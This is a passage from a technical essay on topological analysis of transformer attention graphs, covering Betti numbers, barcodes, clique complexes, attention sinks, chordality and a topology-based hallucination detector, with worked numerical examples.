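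AlMarri is careful about what follows from this. Rescaling the features doesn't remove the information, but a linear classifier adds up its inputs and can't divide one by another, so it may not use the identity at all. It doesn't need to, though, to be influenced by length. The sum alone is n − 1 − M, which tends to grow with the text. In AlMarri's example of uniform attention, where every token gives every token a weight of 1/n, each bar has length 1 − 1/n and the sum is (n − 1)²/n. That is about 4.2 for six tokens and about 126 for 128 tokens, with nothing but length to distinguish them. (In AlMarri's own test of sentence acceptability, these summaries scored below simpler statistics of the attention matrix.)

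### Which tokens, in which shape, in which direction

The list of tree weights doesn't show which tokens the edges join, although the tree itself does. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya acknowledge at the outset that their method uses neither the order of the tokens nor which token each weight relates to. Kushnareva and colleagues cite work by Phu Mon Htut and colleagues, who built maximum spanning trees from BERT's attention and compared them with the grammatical dependencies of the sentence. That comparison can't be made from a β0 curve because it requires knowing which tokens each edge joins.

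β0 also doesn't capture the shape of the tree. Suppose each token except SEP attends to the next one, with weights 0.30, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and puts nearly all its remaining attention on itself. The tree is then a chain in sentence order. If each token instead sends the same weight to SEP, the tree is a star with SEP at its centre. At every threshold above the negligible leftover weights, the two graphs have the same β0, and both have β1 = 0. Filling in cliques wouldn't distinguish them, because neither graph has a triangle.

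Real heads take both shapes. For the sentence "There is snowing today.", Cherniavskii and colleagues show a head in layer 1 of BERT whose tree is a chain, because tokens attend to the next token, and a head in layer 9 whose tree is a star around SEP. The barcodes of these two heads differ only because their weights differ. Kushnareva and colleagues relate the two shapes to "concatenation" and "radiation", linguists' terms for ways a word acquires new meanings. The component features in their paper can't distinguish the two shapes, but a separate group of features can. These measure how far the graph is from fixed patterns such as "every token attends to the next" or "every token attends to SEP".

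Direction disappears at an earlier step, when symmetrization replaces two weights by one. If every token in the chain attended to the previous token instead of the next, with the same weights on the same pairs, the graph would be the same. AlMarri gives an example with three tokens in which averaging removes even more. Start with uniform attention, so that all nine weights are 1/3. Then add a small amount ε to the weights from token 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, and subtract ε from the weights in the opposite directions. Every row still sums to 1. Attention now circulates around the three tokens, but the average for each pair is still

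((1/3 + ε) + (1/3 − ε)) / 2 = 1/3

so both finite bars still have length 2/3. The circulation has no effect on β0 at any threshold, however large it is (up to the limit of 1/3, where weights would become negative). A direct measure of asymmetry, the average difference between a_ij and a_ji over all entries of the matrix, rises from 0 to 4ε/3. The same thing happens in larger matrices whenever the change adds to one direction exactly what it takes from the other and leaves the row sums alone.

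Taking the maximum instead of the average preserves some of this information. Each pair then has weight 1/3 + ε and the bars shorten to 2/3 − ε, so the barcode reflects the strength of the circulation. It doesn't reflect the direction, because attention running from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 gives the same maxima. In a causal model, every edge is known to run from the later token to the earlier one, so symmetrization alone loses no information, but discarding the names of the tokens does.

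### A spanning forest as a hallucination score

A method can also keep a little information about which tokens are which. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) separates prompt tokens from response tokens. Its detector, TOHA, is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. A hallucination here is a response that the documents don't support.

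TOHA measures a "topological divergence" between the prompt and the response in a head's attention graph. Bazarova and colleagues prove that this score reduces to a spanning-tree calculation. It is the total length of the shortest forest that attaches every response token to the prompt, where an edge of weight w has length 1 − w. A forest is a graph without loops that may have several components. Here, each response token must connect to some prompt token, either directly or through other response tokens.

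If we shrink the whole prompt to a single vertex, a response of r tokens gives a graph with r + 1 vertices, and the forest becomes its spanning tree, with r edges. The divergence is the sum of the finite component bars of this smaller graph. Bazarova and colleagues divide it by r, so a head's score is the average edge length, which is 1 minus the average attention weight along the forest. This is H0M with the prompt counted as one token. Dividing by r also removes the most direct effect of response length, which H0S on the whole text retains. The final score is an average over at most ten selected heads.

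A small example with causal attention shows what raises the score. The tokens, in order, are p and q in the prompt and x and y in the response.

| | p | q | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | – |
| **y** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The heaviest available edge is xy, at 0.50, and the next is yp, at 0.40. These two attach the whole response, so the divergence is 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 and the score is 0.55. But token x attends to the prompt with a weight of only 0.10. It counts as attached only because y attends to both x and p, and x can't have received anything from y in this head because x comes before y. If each response token had to be attached through its own attention to earlier tokens, x would need the edge xp, and the score would be (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70. The undirected forest can therefore make a response look better connected to its source than the flow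 of attention allows.

The forest also doesn't record which part of the prompt a response token reaches. The first token of a prompt often gets a large share of attention whatever the text is about. An edge to that token shortens the forest as much as an equally heavy edge to the passage containing the answer. This may be one reason the choice of heads matters.

The main empirical result is that certain heads have higher divergence when the response is hallucinated. Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA achieved state-of-the-art or competitive results on several benchmarks. Voronkova and colleagues later tested two versions of TOHA on detecting generated code that doesn't work. One used the average score, and the other used a classifier trained on the selected heads' divergences. Their own method, CodeTD, outperformed both.

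## What the loop count says about common attention patterns

Many attention heads follow one of a few simple patterns. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) lists three that appear in plots of BERT's attention matrices: a diagonal stripe, a vertical stripe (where most tokens attend to the same one), and nearly even attention to everything. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that four of BERT's heads give the previous token more than half of their attention on average, five do the same for the next token, and over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. Researchers call a token like SEP, which draws much attention but carries little meaning, an attention sink. In GPT-style models, the sink is usually the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) that this token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of the heads of LLaMA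 and similar models.

### Betti numbers of idealized heads

Suppose each token divides its attention evenly among the tokens that its pattern prescribes and gives next to nothing to the others. For a text of n tokens, the patterns have these counts:

| Pattern | Thresholds | Edges | β0 | Graph β1 | β1 for n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends to itself | any | 0 | n | 0 | 0 |
| Previous token (chain) | t < 1 | n − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
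| One sink (star) | t < 1 | n − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First token as sink, plus previous token | t < 1/2 | 2n − 3 | 1 | n − 2 | 126 |
| The w previous tokens | t < 1/w | wn − w(w + 1)/2 | 1 | (w − 1)(2n − w − 2)/2 | 498 for w = 5 |
| Uniform, bidirectional | t ≤ 1/n | n(n − 1)/2 | 1 | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | 8,001 |
| Uniform, bidirectional | t > 1/n | 0 | n | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform, causal (m is 1/t rounded down, at most n) | t ≥ 1/n | m(m − 1)/2 | n − m + 1 | (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 | 36 for m = 10 |

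The chain and the star again have identical Betti numbers.

A head that splits its attention between the first token and the previous one combines the two graphs. Each has n − 1 edges, but they share the edge between the first and second tokens, so the combined graph has 2n − 3 edges and (2n − 3) − n + 1 = n − 2 loops. For this head, β1 therefore depends only on the length of the text, with 28 loops for 30 tokens and 126 loops for 128 tokens.

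A local window connects every pair of tokens at most w places apart. There are n − 1 pairs of neighbours, n − 2 pairs two places apart, and so on down to n − w pairs w places apart. The total is wn − w(w + 1)/2 pairs, and subtracting n − 1 gives the number of loops. The window is the chain when w = 1 and the complete graph when w = n − 1.

Under uniform attention in a bidirectional model, all the edges appear at the same threshold, 1/n. In a causal model, the i-th token can attend only to itself and the i − 1 tokens before it, and gives each of them 1/i. At t = 0.1, the first ten tokens are therefore all joined to one another and every later token is isolated, so all 36 loops are among the first ten tokens.

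The match between chain and star is one case of a general rule. If every token in a causal model has edges to exactly p earlier tokens (or to all of them, where there are fewer than p), the graph has the same Betti numbers as a window of width p, regardless of which earlier tokens the edges go to. This is because the graph has as many edges as the window and is connected, since every token after the first is joined to an earlier one. For example, a head that attends to the two previous tokens and a head that attends to the sink and the previous token both have n − 2 loops.

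Kushnareva and colleagues describe their topological features as dealing with "local structures like chains and cycles", among other things. These features are β0, β1 and three counts from the directed graph: edges, simple directed cycles, and strongly connected components (groups in which every token can reach every other along the arrows). But all five have the same values for a chain (each token attends to the previous one) and a star (each token attends to the first). Leaving self-attention aside, both patterns have n − 1 arrows for n tokens, no directed cycles and n strongly connected components of one token each. Their separate pattern features distinguish the two much better, placing them √((2n − 3)/(2n − 1)) apart on a distance scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.996 for 128 tokens.

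In the "There is snowing today." example from Cherniavskii and colleagues, the next-token head forms its chain at t = 0.1 and the SEP head forms its star at t = 0.5. The Betti numbers reflect this difference in strength but not in shape. At 0.05 the next-token head also gains a loop, while the SEP head has none in its barcode. According to an appendix, this count leaves out loops that are just the borders of triangles, so it applies to the clique complex. On the bare graph, the SEP head must also gain loops as the threshold falls, because any link between two words that both attend to SEP closes a triangle.

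### What softmax allows

Every row of the attention matrix sums to 1. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, describe attention as a zero-sum resource for this reason, since a token can give more weight to one token only by taking it from others. This limits the number of edges. A row has room for at most k weights of size t or more, where k is 1/t rounded down. Every edge needs at least one such weight, so

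E ≤ nk

and for a connected graph

β1 ≤ nk − n + 1 = n(k − 1) + 1

For 128 tokens and t = 0.1 the limit is 1,153 loops, compared with 8,001 for the complete graph.

The true maximum is a little lower because at most nine weights in a row can reach 0.1. Ten would use up the whole row, but softmax gives every token a positive weight. This limits a connected graph to 1,025 loops. A graph in several pieces can have one more loop for each extra piece, up to a total of 1,030. In a causal model, the first few tokens have fewer than nine predecessors, so the limit falls to 980, the loop count of a window of nine. At low thresholds, the row sums stop limiting the loop count. For 128 tokens in a bidirectional model, they no longer rule out the complete graph once t is below about 0.016.

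When t is above 1/2, at most one weight in each attention row can reach it, because the row sums to 1. In a causal model, each token then has at most one edge to an earlier token. No loop can form, because the latest token in a loop would need two such edges. The graph is therefore a forest and β1 is 0 for every text, so a finding of "no loops" in a GPT-style model at a threshold of 0.6 follows from softmax and the causal mask. Only β0 can vary. It counts the tokens that give no earlier token a weight of t or more, including the first token, which has no earlier token to attend to.

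Under bidirectional attention, a few loops are still possible. Each row gives at most one edge, so a component with m tokens has at most m edges and therefore at most one loop. A loop has as many edges as tokens, so each of its tokens must supply exactly one edge, and the arrows all point the same way around the loop. The shortest possible loop has three tokens, so a text of 128 tokens has at most 42 loops at these thresholds.

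A strong sink uses up much of the row. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. On average the model gives 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token, and in one layer 83 percent. If every token has an edge to the sink, the star already connects the graph, so

β1 = number of edges between tokens other than the sink

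If a row puts 83 percent of its attention on the sink, the remaining 0.17 is enough for only one other weight of at least 0.1. If it puts 46.7 percent there, the remaining 0.533 is enough for five. If every row of a 128-token text matched these averages, the graph at t = 0.1 could have at most 126 loops in the first case and 620 in the second.

Real rows vary around the average, but measurements fit this picture. Ruscio and colleagues score how close a thresholded graph is to a perfect star. The early layers of Llama-3.2-3B score 0.54 at a threshold of 0.001 and 0.97 at 0.1. The higher threshold removes most links between ordinary tokens and leaves those to the sink. Ruscio and colleagues also report few loops in such models, but their software fills in triangles, which greatly affects the loop count of a graph with a sink.

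### The loop count as a measure of spread

Once the graph is connected, β1 = E − (n − 1), so it measures how many pairs pass the threshold, which depends on how widely the tokens spread their attention. It is easier to interpret as a number of edges per token:

E/n = 1 + (β1 − 1)/n

A connected graph with 100 tokens and 201 loops has 300 edges, or three per token. The number of edges per token is easier to compare between texts of different lengths than the number of loops.

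Before the graph is connected, β1 also depends on whether the edges are concentrated among a few tokens. The 45 edges among the first ten tokens under uniform causal attention form 36 loops, while the 127 edges of a chain through 128 tokens form none.

β1 rises with the spread of attention only while the individual weights stay above the threshold. Suppose a head has causal attention over 128 tokens and t = 0.095. If each token spreads its attention evenly over the ten previous tokens, every weight is at least 0.1 (ignoring the little that goes elsewhere) and the graph has 1,098 loops. If each token spreads its attention over eleven, most weights fall to 1/11, or about 0.091, and those edges disappear. Only the first eleven tokens, which have at most ten predecessors each, are still joined to one another, so β1 drops to 45 even though attention is slightly more spread out. A low β1 can therefore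 mean that attention is very concentrated or very diffuse. β0 doesn't settle which, since a head in which every token attends only to itself has the same Betti numbers as uniform bidirectional attention at a threshold just above 1/n.

Computing β1 at several thresholds helps, because diffuse attention produces many loops at a lower threshold and self-attention doesn't. But if spread is what one wants to know, there are more direct measures. AlMarri uses the average entropy of the rows, where the entropy of a row is −Σ a_ij log a_ij. This is 0 if a token attends to only one token and log w if it attends evenly to w tokens, so it keeps rising from ten tokens to eleven and beyond. Another of AlMarri's measures is the average of the largest weight in each row, which falls as attention spreads. Neither needs a threshold or a graph. (Entropy doesn't distinguish a chain from a star any more than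 β1 does, and it also tends to grow with the length of the text when attention is diffuse.)

### Loops as feedback or circular reasoning

Samaga and colleagues interpret loops more ambitiously. They suggest that a loop could be either a "resonant" structure that reinforces a concept or a "circular reasoning" pathway. They expect loops in factual statements to last through many layers, and hallucinations to produce many loops that soon vanish.

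This is a better hypothesis than "more loops mean more circular reasoning", because it is about which loops persist, and information needs several layers to travel through several tokens. It also has some experimental support. Samaga and colleagues found that their full detection method, which follows changes from layer to layer, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 12.78 percent higher than a version that analysed each layer separately. The changes between layers therefore seem to carry a useful signal.

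The signal isn't necessarily circular reasoning. Attention in these experiments is causal, so information moves only forward through the text, no matter how many layers the model has. Generating more text doesn't create a circuit either, because each new token takes a later position.

A causal loop can represent two routes to the same source. Suppose a late token attends to a fact in the prompt and also to a middle token that itself attends to that fact. The three tokens form a loop, and the late token can receive the fact both directly and through the middle token. This seems to me the most plausible literal sense of "reinforcement". However, the indirect route takes two layers, because the middle token must receive the fact before the late token attends to it. If all three edges are in the same layer, the graph contains a loop, but the fact hasn't yet reached the late token through the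 middle one. Some loops don't contain two routes at all. If two late tokens both attend to the same two early tokens, the four edges form a loop in which no information moves more than one step.

Loops may also last across layers because a common attention pattern does. In a head that attends to the sink and the previous token, every pair of neighbouring tokens forms a triangle with the sink. If this pattern continues from layer to layer, so do its n − 2 loops, and they carry no information about whether the statement is true. Ruling out this explanation would require knowing which tokens the long-lasting loops pass through.

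The other half of the hypothesis is that hallucinations produce short-lived loops, but the method removes many of these. Samaga and colleagues treat short bars as noise, and in their main experiments they discard loops that last fewer than five layers. The classifier in those experiments therefore can't be using the number of loops that vanish within a layer or two.

Voronkova and colleagues give loops a more definite meaning by separating the tokens of the prompt from those that the model generates. They use a filled complex in which the prompt has no loops of its own, so a loop has to leave the prompt, pass through generated tokens and return to the prompt somewhere else. They call this a "detour loop". It disappears once its tokens connect directly to one another, so a long-lasting one indicates generated tokens that link parts of the prompt but are only weakly tied to it. This interpretation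 is possible because the method records which tokens belong to the prompt. A detour loop still isn't feedback, since the generated tokens can't change the prompt.

In BERT, attention can run in a circuit, so the feedback reading is possible. But the undirected β1 can confirm it only above t = 1/2, where every loop is a circuit. At lower thresholds, one needs the edge directions. It would be reasonable to look for a strongly connected component with three or more tokens, since two tokens may simply attend to each other. Even then, information would need several layers to get all the way round. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya propose directed cycles and strongly connected components as future work.

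Studies of circular reasoning use a different kind of graph. In *Topology of Reasoning* (2025), the vertices are states a model passes through while solving a problem, and the arrows show their order. A cycle means the model has returned to an earlier state. On grade-school maths problems, a large reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) averaged about five cycles per sample, while the graphs of its base model mostly had none. The paper associates these cycles with better reasoning, so a model that does return to an earlier state isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

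*Circular Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's internal states with the statements the model writes, and finds that the states collapse into cycles as the model repeats itself. The model starts repeating the same meaning well before it repeats the exact words.

Loops remain ambiguous even when the vertices are whole reasoning steps. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) builds a complex from the distances between steps and proposes that a lasting loop can be a "formal logical closure" or a redundant path that adds nothing to the argument. One has to read the steps to tell which it is.

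## What changes when triangles are filled in

In the clique complex, three mutually joined tokens no longer count as a loop. Longer loops also disappear when several triangles fill them in.

### Subtracting the independent triangles

Filling triangles doesn't change which sets of edges are cycles, so the space of cycles still has dimension E − V + β0. It does turn some of those cycles into boundaries. The boundary map ∂2 takes a set of triangles to the edges that lie on an odd number of them, and its rank is the number of independent boundaries. Dividing the cycles by these boundaries gives

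clique β1 = (E − V + β0) − rank ∂2

Once triangles are filled in, β1 equals the graph's β1 minus the number of independent filled triangles. Triangles are independent if no group of them has boundaries that cancel completely. Four mutually joined tokens form four triangles, but each of the six edges belongs to two of them, so the four boundaries add up to zero and only three triangles are independent. Filling in tetrahedra and larger cliques doesn't change β1 further, because H1 involves only edges and triangles.

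For the six-token sentence, the counts are:

| t | Edges | Triangles | Independent triangles | Graph β1 | Clique β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the triangle CLS–the–cat is filled in, but the five-sided loop through the other words remains open. At 0.08, four triangles fill the whole ring. As the threshold falls further, graph β1 rises to its maximum while clique β1 stays at zero.

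Subtracting all the triangles instead of only the independent ones would give −5 loops at t = 0.05. Rajković (2026), in *Persistent A-homotopy of networks*, warns against the same mistake and works through a real network of marriages between leading families in Renaissance Florence. That graph has six independent loops and three triangles, all of them independent, so its clique β1 is 6 − 3 = 3.

Clique β1 is no longer a function of E, V and β0, since it is 1 for the six-token ring and 0 for the triangle with a chain attached, which have the same E, V and β0. Knowing the number of triangles as well isn't enough. A counterexample is the six-token graph in which the first four tokens are all joined to each other and the remaining edges are 1–5, 5–6 and 6–2. It has nine edges, one component and four triangles, like the running example at t = 0.08. But only three of its triangles are independent,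 and the square 1–5–6–2 is not filled in, so its clique β1 is 1, while the running example's is 0.

The Euler characteristic changes in the same way. With T for the number of triangles and Q for the number of sets of four mutually joined tokens, the two versions are

bare graph: V − E = β0 − β1

clique complex: V − E + T − Q + … = β0 − β1 + β2 − …

where the first sum continues through larger cliques and the second through higher Betti numbers. The two graphs just compared give 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 and 6 − 9 + 4 − 1 = 0. Neither has a void, so the difference of one is the open square. Shuffling the weights among the pairs usually changes the curve of the clique version, unlike that of the bare graph, because the number of triangles depends on which pairs share a token.

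Clique β1 also equals the number of loops with four or more edges in a minimum cycle basis, which is a full set of independent loops chosen to have the smallest possible total length. Rajković proves that filling every simple cycle of at most k edges leaves as many loops as the basis has members longer than k, and clique β1 is the case k = 3. At t = 0.20 the basis consists of the triangle and the five-sided loop, so clique β1 is 1. Rajković also fills squares (k = 4), which leaves two loops in the Florentine network, both pentagons.

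### How loops end

In the bare graph, nothing fills a loop, so its bar never ends. A program may cut the bar off at distance 1, where the weights reach zero. If an edge of weight w closes the loop, the bar starts at distance 1 − w and has length w, so its "lifetime" is just the weight of that edge. Loop lifetimes are informative only in the clique complex, where a bar ends at a separate step, when triangles fill the loop.

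*Classification of weighted networks through mesoscale homological features* (Sizemore, Giusti and Bassett, 2015) illustrates such an event with a loop of six edges. Later edges cut across the loop and shorten it, until one last edge divides the remaining square into two triangles. The loop in the six-token sentence fills in the same way. The edge CLS–SEP closes the loop at distance 0.75 (a weight of 0.25), and CLS–cat shortens it to five sides at 0.78. At 0.92, CLS–sat and sat–SEP appear together and cut it into triangles. The barcode therefore has a single H1 bar, from 0.75 to 0.92.

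The bare graph has ten loops by the end, so nine of them leave no trace in this barcode. The reason is that most edges complete a triangle at the moment they close a loop. When an edge arrives between two tokens of the same component, there are three cases:

- The two tokens have no common neighbour. The edge lies on no triangle and opens a loop, as CLS–SEP does.
- They have common neighbours, and edges among these connect them all into one group. The new triangles fill the new loop at once and β1 doesn't change. CLS–cat is an example, with "the" as the only common neighbour.
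- The common neighbours form several separate groups. The new triangles can then also fill older loops, at most one fewer than the number of groups. When sat–SEP arrives, its ends have "down" and CLS as common neighbours, which share no edge, and the ring closes.

Clique β1 can therefore fall as well as rise, while graph β1 can only rise. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019), which describes a widely used program for computing these barcodes, reports that most of the pairs of events the program finds have zero length, and gives methods for finding many of them with little computation.

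How long a loop lasts depends on how soon the missing edges are added. For distances between points in space, the triangle inequality means that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C, so the third edge of a triangle can't come much later than the other two. Sizemore and colleagues use this to explain why spatial networks have fewer lasting loops than random ones. Attention distances can violate the inequality. In the example, sat–down has length 0.50 and down–SEP has length 0.40, but sat–SEP has length 0.92, which is more than their sum. AlMarri points out that the component barcode doesn't require the triangle inequality, and neither does the clique complex, since a set of tokens is filled in as soon as all its pairs are joined. But without the inequality, expectations about bar lengths can't be carried over from point clouds.

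Lifetimes also depend on the direction of the filtration. Snopov and Golubinsky (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, use the mean, variance and maximum of H1 lifespans, among other features, to look for security flaws in program code. They use the larger of the two attention weights as the distance instead of subtracting it from 1, so the weakest links enter first. With the example's weights, this gives two H1 bars instead of one, from 0.05 to 0.30 and from 0.08 to 0.25. The first comes from a square through "the", "down", "cat" and SEP, whose sides have weights of only 0.03 and 0.05. A long-lived loop in this filtration is a ring of tokens that barely attend to their neighbours on the ring.

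### A token joined to all the others

If one token h, the hub, shares an edge with each of the other n − 1 tokens, the clique complex has no loops or voids. The hub's edges, called spokes, form a spanning tree, so the graph is connected and graph β1 is E − (n − 1). Each of the remaining E − (n − 1) edges joins two neighbours of h, so it forms a triangle with h. These triangles are independent because each contains a non-spoke edge that none of the others contains. Subtracting the number of these triangles from graph β1 therefore gives zero for the clique complex's β1.

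The same argument works for voids, one dimension higher. In any closed shell of triangles, each triangle that doesn't touch h forms a solid tetrahedron with h. Neighbouring tetrahedra share a wall, and the shared walls cancel, leaving exactly the original shell, so the shell is the boundary of something solid. A complex with such a hub is called a cone, with h as its apex. Rajković notes that any token together with its neighbours forms a cone, so no open loop can lie entirely within one token's neighbourhood.

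For the head that attends to the first token and the previous token, filling in the triangles removes all n − 2 loops of the bare graph, by the hub result.

The result holds only if the sink reaches every token, which not all sinks do. Ruscio and colleagues call a token a sink if a large enough share of tokens, typically set between 30 and 50 percent, attend to it above a cutoff. A token can meet that definition and have no edge to half the text. On the other hand, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in some heads the scores that enter the softmax favour the sink by a large and consistent margin across varied inputs. If the sink's score exceeds every other score in a row by g, its weight in that row is at least

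1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

In a causal model with 128 tokens, if the sink's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 5 in every row, the sink's attention weight is at least about 0.54 in every row. The head's clique complex then has no loops at any threshold. At thresholds up to about 0.54, every other token is connected to the sink, so triangles fill in any loop. At thresholds above 1/2, the graph is a forest, so it has no loops to fill.

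If a few tokens give the sink less attention than t, the two loop counts move in opposite directions. In the head with n − 2 triangles, when one token in the middle of the text does this, the graph loses an edge and graph β1 falls by one. The two triangles on that edge also disappear, which leaves an open square through the sink, the token and its two neighbours in the text, so clique β1 rises by one. With 30 tokens, three such gaps in separate places change graph β1 from 28 to 25 and clique β1 from 0 to 3. A gap of several consecutive tokens opens one longer loop, or none if they are the last tokens of the text. For this kind of head, clique β1 therefore counts interruptions in the attention to the sink.

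Ruscio and colleagues take the low clique β1 of models where the first token dominates as a sign of star-like graphs. A star has clique β1 = 0, but so does a hub with thousands of extra links among the other tokens, and so does the complete graph. Their direct measure of how star-like a graph is gives better evidence. The hub result makes their other finding, that the early layers of BERT-style models have many loops, more informative, because a large clique β1 at some threshold means that no token is joined to all the others at that threshold.

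Other networks show the same effect. Sizemore and colleagues computed barcodes for 14 standard models of weighted networks with 83 vertices each and sorted them into four classes. One class, called "Coned", had the fewest loops and voids because a few strongly connected vertices formed cones with their neighbours. One model in this class weights each pair of vertices by the dot product of two random points in a cube, and it had no loops or voids. Attention scores are also dot products, although softmax then rescales each row.

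The blog post *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture* (2025) compares the H1 bars of each head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the first token, which is the sink. The prompt was the sentence about the quick brown fox, twice in a row. Removing the sink created loops in deeper layers and destroyed them in some earlier heads. The geometry alone can explain both results. A hub fills in any loops among the other tokens, so removing it can expose them, while removing a token that is part of a ring, like CLS at t = 0.25, breaks the ring. The author infers that the model uses the sink to suppress copying from the earlier sentence, but loops can appear after the removal of any hub, whatever its function. The author also concedes that the analysis seems to hold only for this model and prompt.

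### The enclosing radius

Since every pair of tokens eventually shares an edge, a hub must appear at some level. After that the complex remains a cone, and computing further is pointless. Bauer's Ripser uses this to decide where to stop. Unless the user sets a limit, it stops at the enclosing radius,

min over x of (max over y of d(x, y))

One finds the distance from each token to the token farthest from it, then takes the smallest of these distances. Bauer credits the idea to Gregory Henselman-Petrusek, whose program Eirene also uses it.

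In terms of attention, the enclosing radius is set by the token whose weakest link is strongest. In the six-token example, the weakest link is 0.05 for CLS, "cat" and "sat" and 0.03 for the other three tokens, so the enclosing radius is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Ripser does not need the last two edges, which arrive at 0.97. The H1 bar had already ended at 0.92, because triangles can fill a loop before any token is linked to all the others.

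Every bar for a loop or void must end by the enclosing radius, so none is infinite in a full computation. A strong sink also limits how long these bars can be. Suppose every later token in a causal model gives the first token a weight of at least 0.3, the lower end of the 30 to 40 percent that Ruscio and colleagues describe as typical. The enclosing radius is then at most 0.70. No loop can appear before distance 0.50, because the graph is a forest at thresholds above 1/2. Every H1 bar therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.70 and is at most 0.20 long, regardless of the length of the text.

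### Two meanings of H1 in one paper

Kushnareva and colleagues give their classifier both β1 of the bare graph at fixed thresholds and features of the H1 barcode of the clique complex. The barcode features include the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, and the start and end of the longest finite bar.

Most of these barcode features would make no sense on a bare graph, because the sum of the bar lengths would be infinite and there would be no longest finite bar. The appendix resolves this by introducing the clique complex, another object "commonly associated with a graph", and names Ripser++, described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), as the software for it.

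For the six-token sentence, the barcode features would describe a single bar of length 0.17. At t = 0.05 that bar has already ended, while the threshold feature counts eight loops. Both are correct. They differ because the threshold feature counts the eight independent triangles as loops, while the barcode treats triangles as filled in.

Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya's argument for using Betti numbers alone applies to the bare graph but not to these H1 barcodes. When a clique complex has several open loops, its Betti numbers don't always show which loop ended. Leaving out the barcodes therefore discards information that graph β1 doesn't provide.

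That information may not justify the computation it requires. A text of 128 tokens has 341,376 possible triangles for each head, compared with 8,128 edges. Kushnareva and colleagues note that the H1 barcodes and the counts of simple directed cycles take the most computation of all their features, and that dropping both makes the method much faster with a minor loss in performance.

### Chordal graphs

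*Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* adds a related feature called chordality. A graph is chordal if every simple cycle of four or more edges has a chord, which is an edge between two of the cycle's tokens that aren't next to each other on it. The feature is a yes or no for each attention graph, and the paper suggests that it could carry information about groups of subject, verb and object.

The paper's example is an attention head applied to "John sang beautifully". At a threshold of 0.1, its graph has five tokens and eight edges, and therefore four independent loops. CLS, "sang", "beautifully" and SEP are all joined to one another, and "John" is joined to "sang" and "beautifully". The graph is chordal, and filling in its five triangles, four of which are independent, removes all four loops, so clique β1 is 0. Raising the threshold to 0.16 removes the edges sang–CLS and beautifully–SEP. This leaves the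 square sang–beautifully–CLS–SEP without a chord, so the graph is no longer chordal and clique β1 is 1.

Chordal graphs always have clique β1 = 0. The proof uses a theorem of Gabriel Dirac, which *Beyond recognizing well-covered graphs* (2024) states in the form needed here. A graph is chordal exactly when its vertices can be ordered so that the earlier neighbours of each vertex are all joined to one another. We add the tokens in that order. A new token with no earlier neighbours starts a component, and one with a single earlier neighbour adds an edge but no loop. A token with k ≥ 2 earlier neighbours adds k edges, which create k − 1 independent loops in the bare graph. It also forms a triangle with the first of these neighbours and each of the other k − 1. Each of these triangles has a new edge that the others lack, so the triangles are independent and fill all the new loops.

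The clique complex of a chordal graph can't have voids either. *A criterion for a monomial ideal to have a linear resolution* (2013) credits Ralf Fröberg with proving that such a complex has no homology above dimension 0.

The graphs of the idealized heads in the previous section are all chordal. If each token attends to the w tokens before it, for instance, those w tokens are also within w positions of one another, so the order of the text satisfies Dirac's condition. A window of five on 128 tokens has 498 loops in the bare graph and none in the clique complex. The clique complexes of the chain, the star, the sink with the previous token, and uniform attention have no loops either. A head with an open loop in its clique complex therefore departs from these patterns. The smallest such loop has four tokens, as when two late tokens attend to the same two early ones, with no edge between the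 two late tokens or between the two early ones.

The converse fails, because a graph can have clique β1 = 0 without being chordal. Adiprasito, Nevo and Samper (2015), in *Higher chordality*, give the cone over a square as an example. Four tokens form a ring with no chord, and a fifth, joined to all of them, fills the ring without adding a chord. They also state that a graph is chordal if and only if every connected induced subgraph (some of the vertices and all the edges between them) has a contractible clique complex. Chordality is therefore a condition on every selection of tokens, while clique β1 is computed only for the whole text.

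A hub is joined to every other token, so any cycle of four or more edges through it has a chord. Adding or removing a hub therefore never changes whether a graph is chordal. In a head whose sink reaches every token, clique β1 is 0 however the remaining edges are arranged, but whether the graph is chordal still depends on how the other tokens attend to one another.

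## Why voids need filled cliques and are seldom found

A void is a closed shell of triangles with a hollow interior. If a graph's cliques are not filled in, β2 is 0 by definition, so that value gives no information about attention.

In the clique complex, β2 can be positive, and we can compute it much as we computed clique β1. Let T be the number of triangles. Of these, rank ∂2 are independent, so T − rank ∂2 is the number of independent closed shells. Some shells have solid interiors because their tokens form tetrahedra. If ∂3 is the map that takes each tetrahedron to its four faces, then

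β2 = (T − rank ∂2) − rank ∂3

At t = 0.05, the six-token sentence has 13 triangles, 8 of them independent, so it has five independent shells. Its six tetrahedra fill all five shells, so β2 = 0.

### The smallest void

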